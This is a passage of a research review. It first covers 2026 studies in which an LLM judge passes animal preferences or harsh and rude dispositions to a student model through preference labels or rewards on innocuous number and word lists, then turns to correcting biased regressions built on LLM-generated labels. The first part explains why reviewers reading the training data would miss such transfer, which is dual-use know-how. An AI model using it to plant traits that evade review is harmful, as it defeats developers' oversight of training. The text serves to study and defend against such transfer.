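*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, by Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), tests whether a judge can pass on a trait through labels alone, rather than through training data that a teacher writes. The student and the judge were copies of the same model, Qwen2.5 7B. The student, which had no instructions about animals, wrote five continuations of each number sequence. The judge had a prompt saying that it loved cats, lions or pandas.

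The judge did not state a choice. The researchers calculated how probable it found each list and compared this with the same model's probability under a neutral prompt:

score = ln P(list, with the animal prompt) − ln P(list, with the neutral prompt)

The highest-scoring list became the preferred one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. There are 20 ways to pick a best and a worst from five lists, so each pair carries at most 4.3 bits of information from the judge.

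Magistrali and colleagues trained some students to imitate the preferred lists and others with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred list more likely relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model. A control student learned from lists picked with the neutral prompt alone. Another student learned from reversed labels, with the rejected list treated as preferred. In DPO, the normal and reversed students train on the same pairs of lists, so any consistent difference between them must come from the labels.

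The table shows how much the probability of choosing the judge's animal changed relative to the control, averaged over 50 wordings of a multiple-choice question with five animals. The paper gives no unit, but the figures are probably percentage points.

| Judge's animal | Imitation, normal | Imitation, reversed | DPO, normal | DPO, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +0.90 | −0.32 | +5.47 | −7.87 |
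| Lion | +1.98 | −0.28 | +9.51 | −3.73 |
| Panda | +1.04 | −0.31 | +0.29 | −1.07 |

All twelve changes were in the expected direction, and DPO had a large effect for cats and lions. For pandas, the normal DPO student gave the animal a higher probability than the reversed student did on only 52% of the questions, which is close to chance. Each figure seems to come from one trained student, and the questions are rewordings of each other, so the differences between animals may be partly due to random variation in training.

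For all three animals, a second round of labelling and training strengthened the effect with imitation but weakened it with DPO, although the abstract mentions only the strengthening.

The scoring method probably made transfer easier than it would be in practice. Subtracting the neutral score removes almost everything the judge has in common with an ordinary model and leaves mainly the effect of the animal prompt. Developers also usually ask a judge for a verdict instead of reading its probabilities. When Magistrali and colleagues asked the prompted judge which of two lists it preferred, the normal student favoured the judge's animal more than the reversed student did on 0% of questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. Labels with no effect would give about 50%, so the labels for cats and lions seem to have pushed the student away from the judge's animal, although the researchers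 interpret the results as robustness to subliminal transfer. A judge that had been trained to prefer the animal produced higher percentages for lions and pandas, but not for cats.

### Reinforcement learning from a single judge

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the comparison with a neutral model. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. The student writes eight answers to a prompt, the judge scores each one, and the scores are put on a common scale:

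advantage = (score − average of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The student learns only from its own outputs and their advantages.

The students were two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B. Each judge was the same model as its student, with a preference for one animal added by a prompt or by extra training. The students wrote lists of invented words or of decimal numbers. As in the previous study, each list's score was the probability the judge assigned to it, except that any list naming either animal under study received the lowest score in its group. The training method is standard, but the experiment did not test judges that grade answers against written criteria, as many do in practice.

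Reinforcement learning changes a student in many ways unrelated to animals. Kim and Choi therefore trained students in pairs with the same starting weights and prompts. In one pair, one student's judge preferred elephants and the other's preferred tigers. After 80 training steps, they compared how far each student had moved towards "elephant" and away from "tiger".

The experiment had 48 conditions, which combined two students, two ways of creating the judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. Kim and Choi excluded two conditions because the student produced too few valid lists. They found transfer in 17 of the other 46 at a 5% false-discovery rate, meaning that no more than about 5% of such findings should be false alarms. One more condition, at 5.6%, met only the paper's looser criterion of 10%. In all 18, the students moved towards their judges' animals, and six of the 18 used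 only numbers. The experiment did not detect transfer in the remaining 28, but this doesn't prove that there was none.

The effect was small. Averaged over the 18 conditions, the ratio of the probability of "elephant" to the probability of "tiger" was about 1.07 times as high in the student with the elephant judge as in its paired student. If the paired student were split 50–50 between the two names, the student with the elephant judge would choose "elephant" about 51.7% of the time. When Kim and Choi sampled the students' answers in 12 conditions, the paired students' choices never differed by more than 2 percentage points, and no difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

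Kim and Choi appear to have trained all of the students' weights. If so, not every form of subliminal learning depends on LoRA in the way Nief and colleagues found, though Kim and Choi's effect was far smaller than the one for wolves.

### Why some traits pass and others don't

Kim and Choi explain transfer with a covariance. For each list, let d be half the difference between the advantages the two judges give it, so that d is positive if the elephant judge favours the list more. Let k be how much the student's preference for elephants over tigers would rise if training made that list more likely. For the first training step,

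transfer ≈ η · Σ d · k

where η is the size of the step and the sum runs over all the lists. An invented example with four lists and three possible students shows what this implies:

| List | d | k, student A | k, student B | k, student C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.3 | +2 | +1 | −2 |
| 2 | +0.1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | −0.1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 4 | −0.3 | −2 | +1 | +2 |
| Sum of d · k | | +1.4 | 0 | −1.4 |

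The judges' scores are the same in each case. Student A moves towards elephants because the elephant judge happens to favour lists that push it that way. Student B doesn't move, and student C moves towards tigers. A trait therefore passes to a student only if the judge's scores favour outputs that move that student towards the trait.

The features that carried the trait had little to do with animals. Judges favoured invented words that shared letters with their animal's name. Each animal prompt also made the judge favour larger or smaller numbers, in an order unrelated to the animals' real sizes. Prompts that said the judge hated an animal produced much the same number preferences as prompts that said it loved the animal, and they still produced transfer in three of the six conditions. When both judges' prompts named both animals and differed only in which one the judge liked, the difference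 between their scores fell to a fifth or less. Much of what the student picked up from the judge was probably an association with the animal's name rather than a liking for the animal.

The match between d and k before training had a correlation of 0.49 with the final transfer across 35 conditions. It was much less useful for predicting which conditions would show established transfer, since a rule based on it was right 57% of the time and always predicting "no" would have been right 61% of the time. Both the student and the lists it writes change during training, so a measurement at the start soon goes out of date.

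Kim and Choi also gave both students in a pair the average of the two judges' scores, and transfer disappeared in both conditions they tested. This is a useful check on the measurement, but it doesn't test the covariance account, because two students with identical rewards should differ only by chance under almost any explanation.

### A shared model matters more than a shared family

Both studies' main experiments used a judge built on the student's own model. When Kim and Choi instead used a Qwen judge for the Llama student and a Llama judge for the Qwen student, transfer was not established in any of the 46 conditions. The average effect was about an eighth of the effect with the student's own model, and could have been zero.

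Sharing a model family with the student was not enough for transfer either. Kim and Choi retrained students in eight of the successful conditions with 8-billion-weight judges from both families, and again detected no transfer. The new judges still scored lists differently depending on their animal, but they gave higher scores to different lists. On the same lists, their score differences correlated at most 0.12 with those of the student's own model, so the student was in roughly the position of student B. Lee and colleagues' PaLM 2 judge and student differed in size, so their setup was closer to this one than to one where the judge shares the student's starting weights.

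A judge related to the model that wrote the training data can also inflate the scores developers use to check a student. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained students on answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then had the same three LLMs judge the students. In most comparisons, the judges favoured students trained on the judges' own answers, and the bias was stronger when the judge and the writer of the training data were more closely related. This is another reason to check a student with an unrelated model, although it concerns inflated scores rather than traits passing to the student.

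### Rude, harsh and persuasive judges

Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with judges prompted to value rudeness, harshness or persuasiveness, each paired with a judge prompted to value the opposite or a neutral manner. The students still wrote only invented words or numbers. Six of the 12 conditions showed established transfer at the end of training, four in the judge's direction and two against it. The largest effect was for harshness in the Qwen student that wrote invented words.

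Kim and Choi conclude that a judge's undesirable dispositions reach the student's answers. They base this on how likely the student was to describe itself as harsh or rude, not on whether it treated anyone harshly. The choices implied by those probabilities moved in the judge's direction in three conditions, by at most one percentage point.

The researchers planted all of these traits, but ordinary judges have some that nobody planted. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. When scoring answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, while those built on Gemma did so for words about love and friendship. An earlier comparison used two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same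 preference data. The Llama-based model gave its top score to "freedom", and the Gemma-based model gave its top score to "love". This shows that a judge can have a consistent leaning that its training labels don't explain. These preferences concern the content of an answer, and the study did not test whether they also pass through unrelated text.

### Why reading the labelled texts is not enough

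None of the 2.6 million number lists recorded by Kim and Choi contained an animal's name, so a reviewer would have found nothing to remove. The word lists were almost as free of animal references, except in one condition where one judge preferred slugs and the student sometimes wrote words such as "squishy" and "slithery". The other 17 findings hold without that condition.

Measuring agreement between judges would probably not help much either. The difference between the scores of two judges with different animals accounted for only 0.4% to 4% of the judges' total effect on the student, so their labels would look almost interchangeable. A statistical test could have found the preference for larger or smaller numbers, but only if someone had thought to look for it.

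Kim and Choi propose checking a judge before training by measuring d and k for a list of named traits. In their 12 conditions with undesirable or persuasive judges, the three with the weakest match showed no transfer, and in the other nine the student began to move in the predicted direction. But two of those nine had reversed by the end. The method also can only find traits that are on the list. Using a judge built on a different model is simpler, and it prevented any detectable transfer in these experiments.

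Developers can also test the trained student on subjects unrelated to the labelled task, ideally by comparing it against a second student trained with a different judge. The test would have to compare the probabilities the two students give to possible answers, because sampling answers would have missed nearly all of the transfer Kim and Choi found.

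## Regression coefficients estimated from LLM labels

Social scientists often label texts to compare groups, for example to find out whether one party's speeches attack opponents more often than another's. They put the labels into a regression, a small statistical model whose weights, called coefficients, are the findings. An error in a coefficient therefore makes the answer to the research question wrong, whereas a text classifier may still label most texts correctly when one of its weights is slightly off.

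### How label errors change a difference between groups

In the simplest case, the regression has one explanatory variable, which is 0 for party A's speeches and 1 for party B's. In a linear regression, its coefficient is B's share of "attack" labels minus A's. Two rates determine how labelling errors affect those shares. Sensitivity, another name for recall, is the share of real attacks that the LLM labels as attacks. Specificity is the share of other speeches that it correctly labels as something else. If p is the true share of attacks,

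measured share = sensitivity · p + (1 − specificity) · (1 − p)

If sensitivity and specificity are the same for both parties, subtracting A's measured share from B's gives

measured difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) · true difference

With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the factor is 0.85. True shares of 20% and 30% become 22% and 30.5%, so a difference of 10 percentage points shrinks to 8.5. Errors of this kind make real differences look smaller but don't create false ones.

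Unequal error rates can create a difference between groups where none exists, or reverse the sign of a real one. Suppose both parties attack opponents in 30% of their speeches and the LLM's sensitivity is 90% for both, but its false-positive rate (1 − specificity) is 5% for party A and 12% for party B, perhaps because B's speakers use combative language on every subject. The measured shares are then 30.5% and 35.4%. The estimated difference is 4.9 points, even though the LLM labelled 91% of the speeches correctly. If A's true share were 33% and B's were still 30%, the measured shares would be about 33% and 35%, so A would appear to attack less often than B when it attacks more often.

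Labelling more speeches makes this problem worse. With 100 speeches per party, the false difference has a standard error of 6.6 points, which is too large for the difference to be convincing. With 10,000 per party, the standard error falls to 0.7 points and the difference looks certain. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) similarly distinguishes small errors that mainly shrink coefficients from systematically correlated errors that leave the estimate wrong however large the sample is. In a simulation in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023), the labels were 90% accurate, but the 95% confidence intervals contained the true coefficient only 40% of the time.

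### How often LLM labels change the conclusion

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often regressions on LLM labels and human labels give different results for real texts. They collected 37 tasks, such as labelling the stance of tweets or the ideology of party manifestos, from 21 published datasets. They had 18 LLMs label the texts with several prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts, such as those by male and female authors or those with and without a certain keyword. For each hypothesis, they ran one logistic regression on the human labels and others on the LLM labels, and checked whether the results matched in significance and direction.

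| Source of labels | False positives | Missed differences | Reversed differences | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The false-positive rate covers hypotheses for which the human labels showed no significant difference, and the next two columns cover hypotheses for which the human labels did show one. The overall risk weights the two groups equally, so it is half the sum of the three rates. By this measure, the best LLMs led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. The smallest LLMs did so about half the time, which is hardly better than random labels.

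Random labels rarely produced a false difference, because their errors don't depend on the group. LLM labels produced one three times as often, which suggests that many of their errors are systematic. However, some of these false positives may be real differences that narrowly missed significance with the human labels.

Even when an LLM's labels led to the right conclusion, they usually gave an inaccurate estimate of the size of the difference. GPT-4o's estimates were off by 41% on average, and only 2.7% of them came within 10% of the estimate from human labels.

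Baumann and colleagues fitted another regression to all their results to find out what predicts a wrong conclusion. It explained only 15% of the variation. Of the explained variation, 57% came from whether the human labels showed a significant difference, 21% from the task, and 10% from how close the result was to the significance threshold. The LLM's F1 score accounted for 8%, and the type and detail of the prompt for about 0.1%. The last figure probably understates the value of a good prompt, since any improvement in F1 from the prompt is counted under F1. On one task, even some labels with an F1 of 0.93 led to wrong conclusions half the time.

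Prompts can matter a lot for a single hypothesis, even though they explain little on average. For 94% of the hypotheses without a significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 70%. A researcher could therefore try several reasonable prompts and report the one that gives the desired result. Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing and registering the models and prompts before the analysis.

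The best models in this experiment are now well out of date, and they were limited to 20 tokens per answer, which left no room for reasoning. Current LLMs probably have lower error rates, but they can still make more mistakes on one group's texts than on another's.

### Treating the human labels as the truth

Baumann and colleagues found no significant correlation between the risk of a wrong conclusion and how well human annotators agreed on the task. They concluded that high human agreement is no reason to trust LLM labels in a regression. But the test was weak because they had first removed the texts on which annotators disagreed. As a result, most tasks for which they could calculate Krippendorff's alpha had an alpha of exactly 1, whether or not people had found them difficult.

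The human labels also served as the truth in every comparison. Removing disputed texts should have eliminated many ambiguous cases, but many tasks had only one human label per text, so their disputed texts couldn't be identified. If LLMs agree with people on these tasks about as often as people agree with each other, as Nakamura and colleagues found for political texts, some of the conclusions counted as wrong come from a different but defensible reading of the texts.

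A second team of human coders would also have reached different conclusions on some hypotheses, particularly those near the significance threshold, where the LLMs' false-positive rate approached 70%. Baumann and colleagues compared the LLMs only with random baselines, so their results don't show how much of the 31% comes from LLM mistakes and how much from ordinary variation between careful coders.

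Baumann and colleagues confirmed that labels from an LLM that passes the alternative annotator test can still produce an invalid regression. The test compares labels text by text, so it can't show whether errors are more common in one of the groups being compared.

### Correcting the labels with a random human check

A researcher can correct the coefficient without finding every mistake. Two methods, design-based supervised learning (DSL) and prediction-powered inference (PPI), combine LLM labels for all the texts with human labels for a random sample. Both build on a corrected label:

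corrected label = LLM label + (R/π) · (human label − LLM label)

R is 1 if a person checked the text and 0 if not, and π is the probability that the text was chosen for checking. In the example of the two parties, an LLM has labelled 10,000 speeches from each, and people check a random 1,000 from each, so π is 0.1. With 1 for "attack" and 0 for anything else, there are four possible results for a checked speech:

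| LLM label | Human label | Corrected label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 + 10 · (0 − 1) = −9 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 + 10 · (1 − 0) = 10 |

Unchecked speeches keep the LLM's label. A label of −9 is meaningless for a single speech, but each mistake found in a 10% sample represents about ten mistakes in the whole collection. Adding up the labels shows the effect:

| | Party A | Party B |
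|---|---|---|
| Speeches the LLM labelled as attacks | 3,050 | 3,540 |
| Missed attacks found by the check | 30 | 30 |
| False attacks found by the check | 35 | 84 |
| Sum of corrected labels | 3,050 + 300 − 350 = 3,000 | 3,540 + 300 − 840 = 3,000 |

Both shares are now 30%, so the false difference is gone. The researcher runs the regression as before, with the corrected labels as the outcome. A real sample would not match the LLM's error rates so exactly, so the corrected difference has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The 2,000 human labels alone would give a standard error of 2.0 points. The uncorrected LLM labels give a standard error of 0.7 points, but their estimate of the difference is biased.

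The method works because R/π averages 1 over many possible samples, so the LLM's label cancels out of the formula on average and leaves the human one, however inaccurate the LLM is. Egami and colleagues prove that the coefficients are correct in large samples if the researcher knows each text's probability of being checked, π, and every text has some chance of being checked. A researcher may check difficult texts more often, as long as π reflects this, but can't check only the difficult ones.

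PPI, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the LLM's labels directly. DSL first trains a model to predict the human label from the LLM's label and other information, such as the speaker's party, then uses that prediction instead of the LLM's label. It trains this model several times on different parts of the data so that a text's own human label never influences its prediction.

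Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, warn against "double-dipping", or using the same human labels to train a predictor and to correct its errors. This makes the predictor seem more accurate than it is and the confidence intervals too narrow. Rewording a prompt until its output matches 250 human labels creates a similar risk, so it would be safer to draw new texts for the correction.

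### How many human labels a valid estimate needs

The LLM's labels reduce the number of human labels required, but by an amount that depends on how closely the two are correlated. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a rule of thumb:

human labels needed with the LLM / human labels needed without it ≈ 1 − ρ²

where ρ is the correlation between LLM and human labels. The rule applies when there are many more LLM labels than human ones, and to a version of PPI that gives the LLM's labels less weight when they are less informative. For yes/no labels, ρ follows from the confusion matrix. The table applies the rule to the two parties and to the letters to the council from the start of the report.

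| Example | Agreement rate | ρ² | Human labels that do the work of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party A's speeches | 94% | 0.72 | 280 |
| Party B's speeches | 89% | 0.56 | 440 |
| Letters: complaints | 75% | 0.24 | 760 |
| Letters: legal threats | 88% | 0.11 | 890 |

The agreement rate is almost the same for party B's speeches and the legal threats, but using the LLM reduces the number of human labels needed by 56% for the speeches and 11% for the threats. Agreement on the threats is high mainly because they are rare.

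Basic PPI, which always gives the LLM's labels full weight, would need about 1,460 human labels for the threats, more than the 1,000 needed without an LLM. Song and colleagues also caution that PPI is not necessarily more precise than using the human labels alone.

Comparing groups takes more labels than estimating a single share. According to Chen and colleagues' formula for two groups, an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between the parties requires about 1,320 human labels per party without the LLM and 480 with it. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many labels in both cases.

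*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* suggests having experts label 5% to 10% of the texts, but precision depends mainly on the number of human labels, not their share. For a collection of 2,000 texts, 5% is only 100 labels. In *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025) found that DSL and PPI became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels, at least for regressions with four explanatory variables.

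### Fewer false positives and more missed effects

Egami and colleagues tested DSL on the simpler task of estimating how common a category is, using 100 human labels per dataset. In a dataset about misinformation, the LLM was right 78% of the time. The share estimated from its uncorrected labels was off by 9 percentage points, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true share less than 1% of the time. With DSL, the intervals contained the true share 96% of the time, and the typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone. In a dataset about toxicity, where the LLM was right only 57% of the time, DSL lowered the typical error by only 0.1 points.

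Baumann and colleagues tested DSL and a related method, confidence-driven inference, in which people check more of the texts that the LLM has probably mislabelled. Replacing some LLM labels with human ones left the false-positive rate at 30% or more. Both corrections lowered it substantially, and confidence-driven inference reached the intended 5% with only 100 human labels. But the corrections increased the share of real differences missed by up to 60 percentage points compared with simple replacement.

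In the two-party example, if B's true share of attacks were 33% and A's were 30%, the corrected regression would find a significant difference about 56% of the time, compared with about 30% for the 2,000 human labels alone. The uncorrected regression would find one almost every time, but would estimate it at 7 points instead of 3. Small differences often lose significance after correction because the corrected regression accounts for the estimate's full uncertainty.

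In theory, a correction should beat the human labels alone, but studies disagree on whether it does. Baumann and colleagues found that human labels alone did better on average. With 1,000 human labels and no LLM, the overall risk of a wrong conclusion was about 20%, lower than with any method that used LLM labels. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues tested two corrections, DSL and PPI, on four datasets with labels from BERT and three LLMs. On average, both came closer to the coefficients from a fully human-labelled dataset than the available expert labels did alone.

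The size of the datasets may explain part of the conflict. In Baumann and colleagues' comparison, the human labels could cover up to 70% of a dataset, so LLM labels could add little. The study also counted a conclusion as correct if it agreed with the regression on all the human labels, which a regression on 70% of them will tend to do. The two studies also measured different things, since a coefficient can move closer to the truth without becoming statistically significant.

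DSL was usually more accurate but less consistent than PPI in Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues' tests. On one dataset of news articles, DSL did worse than both PPI and the expert labels alone at every sample size, and the researchers could not find out why.

### Corrections from 2026

Newer methods are designed to estimate coefficients more accurately from the same number of human labels. *Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) keeps the probabilities that an LLM gives to each category instead of only its first choice. Comments with a 55% and a 95% probability of being hateful would both normally be labeled "hateful", but people are less likely to agree about the first. Wang and Li tested this approach with GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B on datasets about opinion in the news, hate speech and protests. Using probabilities made the corrected coefficients more accurate in all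 nine combinations of LLM and dataset. With DSL, the improvement was worth about 6% to 12% of the human labels in two of the datasets, and less in the third.

Their results also show that correction doesn't always improve accuracy. For the protests, the labels of all three LLMs gave smaller errors without correction than with it. With Claude Sonnet 5's ordinary labels, for example, the typical error was 3.5 points without correction, 4.3 with DSL, and 5.2 with 450 human labels alone. The LLMs' bias was evidently small there, so the correction added more error through random variation than it removed by reducing bias. But a researcher needs human labels to know that the bias is small, and the uncorrected regression's confidence interval doesn't account for it.

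*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing which items people check as the labels come in. Items whose human label is hard to predict are more likely to be selected. The method's confidence intervals remain valid even if the researcher stops as soon as the estimate is precise enough, which is generally not true of ordinary intervals. On data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, the method reached the target precision with about 870 human labels, while the next-best method needed 1,100. It estimates averages, such as how often people prefer one answer, not regression coefficients.

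All these corrections treat the human labels as the truth, so any mistakes in them would affect the coefficient. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) therefore applies the correction twice. Two coders label a random sample of the texts, and an expert reviews a random part of that sample. The expert's decisions correct the coders' labels, and those corrected labels then correct the LLM's. The expert may review more of the texts on which the coders disagree, but must also review some on which they agree, because both coders can make the same mistake. In tests with simulated data and Wikipedia comments, the confidence intervals were about as reliable as intended. Errors were 10% to 17% smaller than with the expert's labels alone when the coders' labels were informative.

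This method treats the label the expert would give as the truth. But a text with no single correct label gives the method nothing to correct towards, so Nakamura and colleagues propose ambiguity-aware bounds that report a range instead.
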